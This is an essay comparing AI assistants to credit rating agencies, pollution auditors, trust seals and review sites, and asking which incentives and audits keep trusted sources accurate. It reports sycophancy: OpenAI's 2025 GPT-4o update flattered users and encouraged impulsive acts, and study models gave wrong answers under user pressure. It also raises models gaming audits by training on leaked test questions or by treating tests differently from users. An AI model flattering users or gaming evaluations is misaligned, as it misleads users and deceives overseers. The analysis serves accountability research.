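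Regulators can delete ratings from a rule more easily than they can replace them. A bank that can't use ratings to judge a bond's risk needs another measure. One suggested replacement was the bank's own model, but the bank has a conflict of interest too. Josephson and Shapiro also find that strict quality requirements can increase rating inflation even if the rules never mention ratings. The requirements make securities harder to sell, so an agency expects less future business and has less reason to protect its reputation. According to Mandel's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2020), the Federal Reserve's rules for buying corporate bonds during the pandemic again referred to the major agencies' ratings.

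S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017 to settle government claims over their pre-crisis ratings, but investors didn't desert the agencies as the model assumes. In the SEC's recent annual counts, S&P, Moody's and Fitch still account for well over 90% of outstanding ratings from recognised agencies, although there are now about ten such agencies.

### How far AI assistants resemble rating agencies

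Subscribers to an assistant, like Moody's original customers, pay for the judgements they use. Advertising is closer to the issuer-pays model, because the money comes from companies whose products the assistant may discuss. But a bond issuer could choose its agency and suppress a rating it disliked, whereas an advertiser can't choose which assistant people ask or stop them from seeing the answer. It can only threaten to spend its money elsewhere. That threat is weaker if the assistant's owner has many small advertisers than if it depends on a few large customers, as the agencies did. In one sample of subprime deals, 12 firms accounted for 80% of the business.

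Credit ratings and AI assistants also differ in how soon their errors show. Many mortgage ratings failed publicly within a year or two. A user may find out the same day that an assistant got a train time wrong, but never find out that it was wrong about a drug. In the numerical example, the agency had a 45% chance of being caught. If that chance were 5% and its reputation were worth 20, inflating ratings would be profitable once 71% of investors were trusting, instead of 92%. So an owner who wanted to slant an assistant's answers would run the least risk on questions where users can't recognise a bad result.

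No law requires anyone to consult an assistant before taking ibuprofen, so assistants have no regulatory license. If an assistant's answers became unreliable, its owner could lose users faster than the rating agencies lost issuers. This could change if, for example, a regulator accepted an approved assistant's answer as proof that a clinic had checked for drug interactions. Clinics would then have a reason to use the assistant even if they doubted its answers, and its owner would be less likely to lose them over those doubts.

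The bond market gives little reason to expect that expert users will keep an assistant reliable for everyone else. Sophisticated investors could avoid an overrated security or bet against it, but they had no reason to warn anyone. Partnoy quotes a banker who looked for the agencies' mistakes because they created opportunities for banks. A pharmacist can't profit from an assistant's mistakes in this way, so she has less reason to keep quiet about them, but also less reason to look for them. Trusting users may also make up a larger share of an assistant's audience than they did of the buyers of mortgage securities, most of whom were professionals.

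Rating errors and an assistant's errors differ in how the damage spreads. When the agencies downgraded mortgage securities, investors rushed to sell, prices fell, and institutions that had borrowed against the securities came under pressure. Wrong advice about ibuprofen can harm many people, but one patient's bleed doesn't make another's more likely. An assistant's owner can also correct an answer without setting off a panic, so it has less reason to delay a better model than S&P had.

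In another respect, assistants are harder to hold to account than rating agencies. Ratings are public and stay on record, so Senate investigators could look up what happened to the AAA securities of 2006. No one outside the company could do the same for the answers an assistant gave users privately last year about drugs.

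## Does competition keep a trusted source honest?

The woman on warfarin can't inspect the answers her assistant gives other people, but if ChatGPT became careless or slanted, she could switch to Gemini or Claude, and OpenAI would lose a user. Many people hope this kind of competition will keep AI assistants honest. People had a similar hope for credit ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) quotes the head of the US investment funds' trade association, who told a Senate committee that robust competition was the best way to keep ratings reliable.

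### How a second rating agency can make things worse

In Bolton and colleagues' model, trusting investors take ratings at face value. When there are two agencies, an issuer sees both proposed ratings and can buy one, both or neither.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of all investments are bad and each agency's private signal is right 90% of the time. If both agencies are honest and err independently, they will disagree about 18% of investments. One good signal and one bad signal cancel out, so half of these investments are bad. But the issuer publishes only the good rating, and a trusting investor who sees it thinks the investment has a 90% chance of being good. The share of investments with a good published rating that are in fact good falls from 90% with one honest agency to 84% with two.

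The second agency does add information, since an investment both agencies rate as good is 99% likely to be good. Investors are worse off because the issuer decides how much of that information they see.

Competition also changes an agency's incentive to lie. An issuer that already has one good rating will pay less for another, so an inflated rating earns less than it would for a monopolist. If all investors are trusting, the gain in the example falls from 12 to about 8.8. But an agency that shares the market has less future business to lose. With a 45% chance of being caught, a monopolist whose reputation is worth 30 stays honest, because its expected penalty of 13.5 exceeds the gain of 12. If a rival enters and cuts the value of that reputation to 15, the expected penalty falls to 6.75, which is less than the gain of about 8.8, so both agencies inflate their ratings.

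Bolton and colleagues conclude that two rating agencies serve the market worse than one over a broad range of conditions. Support for this result is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment that tested the model and did not find the predicted effect. In the experiment, competition lowered the fees agencies could charge and left fewer naive buyers, so inflating ratings was less profitable.

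### What happened when Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn tested the effect of competition using the growth of Fitch, which had long been much smaller than S&P and Moody's. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could check whether S&P and Moody's changed their ratings more where Fitch had grown more. They allowed for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year.

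When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its rivals' ratings of firms were 0.19 steps higher on average, as if about one firm in five had moved up a step, for example from A− to A. For individual bonds, the increase was only about 0.06 steps. Ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, firms with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely as better-rated firms to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

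Becker and Milbourn doubt that rating shopping explains this, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. They think competition from Fitch reduced the future profits that had given the two agencies a reason to protect their reputations.

But Fitch didn't grow at random. It may, for example, have grown fastest in industries whose firms were becoming safer in ways their accounts didn't show, in which case ratings there would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule out such explanations, partly by predicting Fitch's growth from its position in 1995. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence that Fitch made its rivals more lenient is fragile.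 But neither team found that Fitch made them stricter, as it should have if competition keeps rating agencies honest.

Evidence from other countries mostly supports Becker and Milbourn. Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, studied firms in 27 developed markets and found that ratings were stricter after the global agencies had gained market share. They also examined what happened after US regulators recognised a Japanese rating agency in 2007, a decision that had little to do with how the global agencies rated Japanese firms. The global agencies lost market share in Japan and then became more generous to Japanese firms than to firms elsewhere in the region. Stricter ratings are not always more accurate, though. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rating Agencies’ Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (2022), agencies with more market power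 missed fewer defaults but gave more false warnings.

Vu and colleagues examined the credit ratings of 132 countries' governments between 2000 and 2016, and found that the effect of competition depended on the competitor. When Fitch's regional share rose by one standard deviation, Moody's ratings rose by 1.6 steps and S&P's by 1 step. The increase was larger where governments paid for their ratings. But when DBRS, a smaller and more lenient agency, gained share, S&P and Moody's became stricter. Vu and colleagues suggest that the two agencies were trying to undermine the newcomer's credibility instead of matching its leniency. The link between competition and ratings also weakened after regulators in Europe and the United States tightened their supervision, so competition may do less harm when someone else checks the agencies.

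### Readers who want to be told they are right

Competition for issuers' business can make rating agencies lenient, because issuers want good ratings. Newspapers compete for readers instead, and *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) shows that whether this keeps them more honest depends on what readers want.

"The Market for News" gives the example of a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper reports growing fears of a recession, with a photograph of a queue for benefits. Another reports an imminent turnaround and quotes an optimistic stock market strategist. Neither says anything false, but each leaves out facts that don't fit its story.

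In their model, a newspaper receives data d and adds a slant s, so it reports d + s. A reader who believes b dislikes heavy slanting, which lowers her satisfaction by c × s². She also dislikes being contradicted, which lowers it by f × (d + s − b)². The slant that pleases her most is

s = (b − d) × f/(c + f).

If a reader cares only about accuracy, the newspaper doesn't slant its reports, whether or not it has a rival. If she cares equally about accuracy and agreement with her belief, it reports a figure halfway between the data and that belief. When all readers share the belief, a second newspaper chooses the same slant and the two compete only on price.

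When readers disagree, two competing newspapers slant towards opposite sides, often more heavily than a single newspaper would. But someone who reads both can get an accurate picture, because the slants offset each other. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences between readers matter more for accuracy than competition does.

Slant can persist even if readers want only the truth. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) that people who can't check a report judge its source partly by whether the report fits what they already believe. Suppose the woman thinks there is an 80% chance that ibuprofen is safe for her. She also thinks her assistant is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). If it says ibuprofen is unsafe for her, then by Bayes' rule she should lower the chance that it is good from 50% to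 34%. If it says ibuprofen is safe, she should raise that chance to 58%. An owner who wants her to think well of the assistant therefore has a reason to confirm her mistaken belief.

The incentive reverses if she later learns that ibuprofen was unsafe. The chance that the assistant is good then rises to 61% if it had warned her, and falls to 11% if it had reassured her. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, competition can reduce slant because a rival's report makes readers more likely to find out who was right.

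Competition works best when the person who chooses the source wants accuracy and later learns the truth. The issuer who chooses a rating agency wants a high rating, and many bonds take ten years or more to mature. Stock analysts work under better conditions, because the investors who use their forecasts pay for them indirectly and can soon see whether they were right. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found positive effects from competition among analysts. They also cite a study in which the ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P entered a market that another agency had dominated, so those two conditions don't explain everything.

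### Choosing the assistant that agrees

People choose their own assistants, and a programmer can run the code an assistant wrote, so competition should reward assistants that write working code. It may do less to improve drug advice, where errors often stay hidden. On political questions, many people may also prefer an answer that confirms their view.

A user could shop for answers as an issuer shops for ratings. Suppose the woman would rather take ibuprofen and asks up to three assistants, stopping when one says she can. If each wrongly says yes 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, she will get a yes about 14% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because rival models often make the same mistakes. But if the first assistant is sycophantic, it may say yes because she hopes to hear it, and she won't need to ask the others.

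Users' approval can easily lead to sycophancy, as OpenAI found in April 2025. Its update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably amplified the problem. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it beforehand appeared to like it and the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

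The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. This shows that an owner can correct a bad change quickly, whether it fears losing users or regrets the mistake. But the flattery was unusually obvious. If it had been milder, users might have kept giving it a thumbs-up, and perhaps nobody would have complained.

Experiments confirm that people tend to like assistants that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers and had more trust in the sycophantic model's ability and integrity. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant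 was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Still, almost half chose one of the other two assistants, so there is some demand for assistants that don't flatter.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the accuracy and approval of four versions of an assistant, all running on GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told how agreeable to be, and the default version was given neither instruction. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default version and 9% for the most agreeable one.

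Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the accurate version at 3.7 on average, compared with 4.3 for the default. They also found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any other version. But the two agreeable versions scored no higher than the default, which already agreed with users often. An owner may therefore gain little by making a typical assistant even more sycophantic.

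Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so their experiment doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers. Their instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and how often it agreed. If people disliked the accurate version mainly because it was blunt, a company could make it more tactful without making it less accurate.

Measurements of current models fit the idea that sycophancy benefits AI companies only up to a point. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more considerations in favour of the user's initial leaning than against it, but newer models were not more sycophantic than older ones. Competition has therefore not removed the tendency, but it doesn't seem to have made it steadily worse. Some companies are trying to reduce it. *Verbal tics in frontier language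 models* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audit, the average sycophancy score fell slightly, from 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5, on a scale from 1 to 10.

Sycophancy also makes it less useful to consult a second assistant. Reading both a left-wing and a right-wing newspaper helps because they slant in opposite directions. But two sycophantic assistants will both lean towards the user's view, so the second may only strengthen it. Users would probably do better to ask without revealing which answer they want. In Naveed and Fain's study, all four versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test whose questions didn't mention a user's opinion.

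### Why people may not switch

Even a user who cares only about accuracy may not be able to tell which assistant is more accurate. If one assistant gets 5% of her questions wrong and its rival gets 4% wrong, she would need to check about 6,700 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. She could probably tell which one was more pleasant to talk to within an afternoon. Without published test results, companies therefore have more to gain from improving an assistant's manner than from making it slightly more accurate.

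Switching can also mean losing an assistant's memory of earlier conversations. If the woman forgets to mention that she takes warfarin, an assistant with a record of it may still warn her about ibuprofen. A new assistant would have no record of her medicines until she told it. The benefit of memory grows with use, so a slightly more accurate rival might not be worth the trouble of switching. However, OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that this was generally true.

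Switching costs are lower for the many people who already use more than one assistant. They can also help accuracy. If users don't leave as soon as an answer annoys them, an owner can more safely let its assistant disagree with them. The owner also has more future business to protect, which is why Becker and Milbourn think reputation works best when there is only modest competition. But if users would stay whatever happened, the owner would have little to fear from a bad reputation.

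Many people use whichever assistant comes with their phone, so the phone's maker chooses for them. The maker wants customers to like the phone, but it may also want the money that an assistant's owner will pay to be the default. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, according to the US federal judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In 2025, he barred Google from making exclusive deals for its search engine or its Gemini app, but still allowed it to pay for placement.

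Users have even less say over the AI answers in search engines. If the woman distrusts such an answer, she can scroll past it or use a different search engine. Scrolling past takes a second but probably costs the owner much less than losing her would.

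## What has kept auditors, certifiers and review sites honest?

Competition did little to keep credit ratings accurate. Rating agencies are one kind of information intermediary, a body that judges or summarises things other people can't easily inspect. The woman on warfarin relies on several others. If she buys paracetamol online, the shop may display a trust seal, past customers may have reviewed it, and an auditor may have approved its owner's accounts. As with her assistant, she sees their verdicts but not the work behind them. Some intermediaries have been reliable for decades while others have been worse than useless, and comparing them gives some idea of why.

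### How a certifier can profit while revealing almost nothing

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a certifier without rivals may earn the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose people are selling used cars worth anything from nothing to $10,000, with every value equally common. Each owner knows what her car is worth, but buyers know only that the average is $5,000. A certifier charges $5,000 for a certificate and gives one to anybody who pays. Buyers assume that a car without a certificate is worthless. An owner who pays can sell her car for $5,000, which just covers the fee. If she refuses, she also ends up with nothing, so she may as well pay, and if the fee were a dollar lower she would prefer to. The buyers' assumption is correct if only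 the owners of worthless cars refuse.

The certifier therefore takes the full average value of the cars, and buyers learn essentially nothing. Without the certifier, the owners would have sold the same cars at the same price and kept the money. If the certifier instead revealed each car's exact value for a single fee, its most profitable fee would be about $2,500. Only owners of cars worth more than $5,000 would pay, so it would earn $1,250 per car on the market, a quarter as much. The certifier has a reason to fail a car only if the car is so bad that nobody should buy it, which explains the minimal standard.

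*How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) identifies the assumptions behind this result: the seller knows the quality, buyers can see whether she had it tested, and she can't hide the test result. If owners knew no more about their cars than buyers did, refusing a test would reveal nothing, so buyers would pay $5,000 for an uncertified car and the certifier would earn nothing.

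But a certifier can exploit uninformed sellers too if buyers can't tell whether a test took place. A seller without a certificate then looks like someone who got a bad score and hid it. In Haghpanah and colleagues' model, the certifier offers a noisy test that sometimes produces high scores and charges sellers to disclose them. It makes a profit even though the information has no social value, so the size of the certification industry is not evidence that certification is useful.

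The result also depends on there being only one certifier and on product quality being fixed. Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they learn about quality. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, let sellers choose how good to make their products. A certifier then improves buyers' information and gives sellers a reason to raise quality, though not to the level they would choose if buyers knew everything.

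Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, distinguish what a seller already knows from what nobody has yet found out. In their model, a monopoly certifier reveals everything the seller knows but holds back new test results, even if testing costs it nothing. Accurate tests are worth most to sellers with good products. If the certifier also offers accurate tests to weaker sellers, it has to give the stronger sellers a better deal to keep them from choosing the weaker sellers' option. The owner of an AI assistant may not know how often it is wrong about a rare pair of drugs. Users would need a certifier to find out, but a monopoly certifier in this model does too little of that testing.

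### Auditors in Gujarat

The certifiers in these models choose how much to reveal, but they don't lie. Many auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose 233 to follow new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

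- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of a typical audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

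Under the old rules, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than most audits cost to carry out properly. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported. The researchers rechecked some of these plants near the end of the experiment. Auditors had reported that 7% of them exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers found that 59% did. The auditors' particle readings were just below the limit 73% of the time, compared with 19% for the rechecks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

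The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network the experimenters belong to, reports this as a 28% reduction. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

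Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator enforced those limits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed the plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

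### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, fixed payment from a central pool and rechecks, because every plant under the new rules got all three at once. It does rule out the hiring of better auditors as the explanation, because many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones. It also rules out auditors simply having more money, which would have affected their work everywhere.

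There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so another change could explain the rise. Auditors also seem to have reported more accurately under the old rules after their work under those rules had been rechecked.

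Duflo and colleagues think that rechecks, random assignment and adequate fees depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor can keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when someone rechecks the work. And if the fee is too low to pay for measurements, a randomly assigned auditor may not take them.

Rechecking even a modest share of readings makes routine cheating risky. A Gujarat audit team could cover up to 15 plants a year. If it invented one reading at each of 15 plants, and each invented reading had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, the team would have about a 3.5% chance (0.8¹⁵) of avoiding being caught.

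Gujarat introduced random assignment and set fees across the state in 2015. The regulator had approved rechecks in 2012, but they were still not in place in 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. Because the experiment tested the package as a whole, its results don't show how much of the benefit remains without the rechecks. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors but leave fees to later guidelines.

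### Trust seals on untrustworthy sites

TRUSTe sold websites a seal to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million popular ones. He used data from SiteAdvisor to assess how the sites behaved. Its software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to check for spyware. Of the sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one.

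In Edelman's data, trustworthy sites were less than half as likely as untrustworthy ones to have the seal, so a visitor who knew this should have trusted a site less if it had the seal.

One explanation is that dishonest sites had the most to gain from looking safe and could get certified easily. TRUSTe relied heavily on sites' descriptions of their own practices and earned a fee only if it issued a certificate. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. Between January 2003 and the time of the study, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a site to change anything. Its early members were mostly reputable. By Edelman's estimate, the untrustworthy share of all its members rose from zero in 1998 to 3.4% in January 2006, so later members may have profited from the reputation earlier ones had built.

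Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had never promised to prevent, such as large amounts of email. TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. But the US Federal Trade Commission later supported part of the criticism, alleging in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case.

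A rival seal, BBBOnLine, also charged the sites it certified but checked them more strictly. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, though the sample is too small to show reliably that sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it. The checks were slow, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new applicants. TRUSTe's weaker seal survived, perhaps because many visitors couldn't tell the difference.

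### Fake reviews and inflated ratings

This conflict of interest can also affect review sites, because sellers can pose as customers. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared hotels' ratings on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post a review, with their ratings on Expedia, where only people who had booked a room could. Small independent hotels have more to gain from faking reviews than hotels in large chains, which risk damaging the whole chain's name. The independents had relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, and hotels near them had relatively more bad ones. This suggests that some reviews were fake, since ordinary differences in quality should have appeared on both sites.

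Requiring a purchase makes fake reviews more expensive but doesn't stop them. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio followed Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through Facebook groups and refunded their purchases. Ratings and sales rose at first. After the sellers stopped recruiting, ratings fell as disappointed customers left one-star reviews. Amazon deleted many of the fake reviews, but took more than 100 days on average, by which time many people had bought the products.

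Ratings can also become uninformative without fraud. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers found that nearly 95% of Airbnb properties had an average of at least 4.5 stars out of five, while hotels on TripAdvisor averaged 3.8. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden studied an online labour market where ratings rose over several years by more than better work could explain. An employer who leaves a bad rating harms a worker and may face complaints, while the benefit goes to strangers. When the site asked employers for private feedback that workers wouldn't see, the answers were more candid and predicted later performance better. Nobody had paid these raters to be generous, so removing financial ties between raters and the people they rate would not have solved the problem.

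### Arthur Andersen and the limits of reputation

The case of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, suggests that fear for its reputation is not enough to keep an intermediary honest. Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which used partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, together less than 0.6% of Andersen's annual worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. If exposure would destroy Andersen, keeping Enron's fees was worth the risk only if exposure was very unlikely.

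In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew there was a risk, but they kept Enron after noting that its fees might reach $100 million a year. Andersen later took one of its own accounting experts off Enron matters after he objected to the company's accounting and Enron complained about him. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Andersen staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It gave up auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

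Part of the explanation may be that the firm and its partners had different amounts at stake. Suppose a partner works mainly for one client, and losing that client would cost him half his future income, while a scandal would cost him all of it. If he would lose the client by refusing to approve false accounts, he is better off on average approving them as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. The firm would still expect to lose far more than it gained, because his colleagues share the loss of reputation while he gets most of the benefit of keeping the client.

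Investors seem to have valued Andersen's reputation. Chaney and Philipich (2002) found in *Shredded Reputation* that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell when it admitted shredding Enron documents, although other news may have contributed. Andersen does not seem to have been unusually careless. Eisenberg and Macey later found that its large clients had to correct their accounts about as often as those of the other big audit firms. Duflo and colleagues conclude from American experience that auditors need regulatory oversight even when they are few, large and have valuable reputations.

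After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect auditors' work and restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audited. Congress didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the SEC had recommended it, and companies still choose and pay their auditors. Even so, inspections appear to help. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States and found signs of better audits in countries that allowed the board's inspections than in countries that blocked them.

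### Which conditions matter most?

These cases suggest that who pays an intermediary matters less than whether the party under review can choose it and reward a favourable verdict. Plants in Gujarat still pay for their audits, but since 2015 the fee has been fixed and software has chosen the auditor. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that certification can even make a market more transparent when sellers pay for it than when buyers do. Buyers can infer that a seller who declines certification has something to hide, but they learn nothing when a buyer declines to pay for a test. A certifier that sells to buyers also has an incentive to keep the market opaque, because buyers who already know the quality don't need a test. This argument assumes the certifier is honest, so it applies to Gujarat only if someone rechecks the auditors.

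Manufacturers choose and pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which has tested the safety of electrical products since 1894. But fire insurers, who would have paid for its mistakes, backed it from the start, and its inspectors visit factories unannounced to check that products still match the samples it approved. UL gives products a pass or fail and usually keeps the detailed results confidential (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018). *Coarse Grades*, the paper that describes this practice, shows that even a certifier that only wants to inform the public may prefer coarse grades, because sellers with middling products are then more willing to take part. So a certifier that reveals little isn't necessarily serving the sellers.

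Quick discovery of errors can partly replace routine rechecks. Consumer Reports, an American magazine that takes no advertising and buys the products it tests, reported in January 2007 that most of the infant car seats it had tested performed badly in crashes. The national road safety agency examined the tests and found that the side impacts had been much faster than the magazine had stated. The magazine withdrew the report within two weeks. It had made the mistake despite being independent of manufacturers, but it had published enough for others to find the error, and both the agency and the manufacturers had good reason to check.

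The penalty for an error also has to fall on the people who can prevent it. Andersen's collapse was as severe a penalty as a firm can suffer, but it came after years of bad audits and also hurt thousands of employees who had never worked for Enron. A Gujarat auditor whose readings didn't match the rechecks lost up to a third of the next fee. This penalty was far smaller but much more likely, and it fell on the firm that had taken the readings.

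Kosher certification in the United States is perhaps the closest parallel to drug advice, because someone who eats the food usually can't tell whether the certifier made a mistake. Food companies choose and pay the certifying agencies, yet the legal scholar Timothy Lytton argues in *Kosher* (2013) that the system became reliable after a long history of fraud. The agencies depend on one another's judgements, since a biscuit that one agency certifies may contain oil that another certified, so each has a reason to watch for the others' mistakes. Observant customers also complain and share warnings. AI companies could check one another's assistants, but checking works only if the checker can recognise the error. A kosher inspector can visit the factory, but a rival's model may miss outdated drug advice because it learned the same advice.

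## Which safeguards would keep trust in AI assistants warranted?

Most safeguards for AI assistants depend on people other than the user. A woman taking warfarin can check an answer by opening a link or calling a pharmacy, but she can't test thousands of answers, find out what changed in last week's update, or fund the people who revise drug guidance. A pharmacist could catch outdated drug advice that a rival company's model would miss, but somebody has to pay her to look for it and publish her findings.

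### A framework from Google

Marchal and colleagues give one of the fullest accounts of what would make such a system trustworthy. They write mainly about future "agents" that gather information and act with little supervision, but most of their proposals would suit today's assistants too. They want an agent to have three properties:

- Competence. Experts test the agent in each field against agreed thresholds before people rely on it there. They also test whether it keeps up with events. For example, an agent that learns that Leo XIV is the new pope should also update what it says about the Church's views.
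- Falsifiability. The agent sets out its evidence, explains how it weighed conflicting sources, and states the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.
- Epistemic virtue. The agent behaves as an honest inquirer would, by avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of its knowledge and changing its conclusions when the evidence changes.

They would support these properties with provenance records, which show who or what produced a piece of content, and with "knowledge sanctuaries", which are protected, human-vetted collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge maintained by libraries, universities and similar bodies. They also suggest a public log of significant model updates and want the public to help decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine.

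The whole team works for Google, which supplies assistants itself. That is no reason to dismiss the framework, since several of its proposals would cost Google money or expose its mistakes. But the team says much more about what a good agent would be like than about who would make companies build one. They call for independent benchmarking but don't settle who should choose and pay the testers.

### Audits on hidden questions

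Independent audits could find errors and slants that no single user can see. Suppose a public body employs pharmacists to write questions about drugs and agree on the right answers. It puts the questions to each assistant through ordinary accounts and publishes an error rate for each subject. If an assistant is wrong about 10% of the time, the auditors need about 860 questions to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. A pharmacist who spent five minutes on each answer could grade them all in about 72 hours. An audit of one assistant on one subject is therefore affordable, but the auditors would have to repeat it whenever the product changed substantially.

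The questions have to stay hidden because a developer could otherwise train its model on them. If half the questions leaked and the developer corrected only those answers, an assistant with a true error rate of 10% would appear to have a rate of 5%. Asking the questions through ordinary accounts makes it harder for a company to treat a test differently from a customer's question. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and the difference came to light when researchers measured the exhaust on the road. But outsiders can't check an auditor whose questions stay secret forever, so the auditor should publish each batch after its last use.

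Developers could pay for audits through a common fund, and a regulator could assign auditors at random and have someone else recheck a sample of their work, as in the Gujarat experiment. That experiment is strong evidence that such rules make factory auditors more honest, but nobody has run a comparable trial with AI assistants.

Broadcasters, consumer groups and fact-checkers already test assistants without funding from developers, though only occasionally and on a few subjects. MLCommons, a consortium that includes AI companies, keeps a set of test prompts private for its AILuminate benchmark, but it mainly tests whether models give hazardous replies, not whether they get everyday facts right.

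An audit could fail if the auditors graded answers with a model that makes the same mistakes as the assistant. A government that appointed the auditors could also press them to mark politically awkward answers as wrong, which is a reason to have several auditors in different countries. No audit can cover every rare combination of two drugs, so auditors would do best to concentrate on questions where a wrong answer is dangerous and users are unlikely to notice it.

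### Developers' tests of political neutrality

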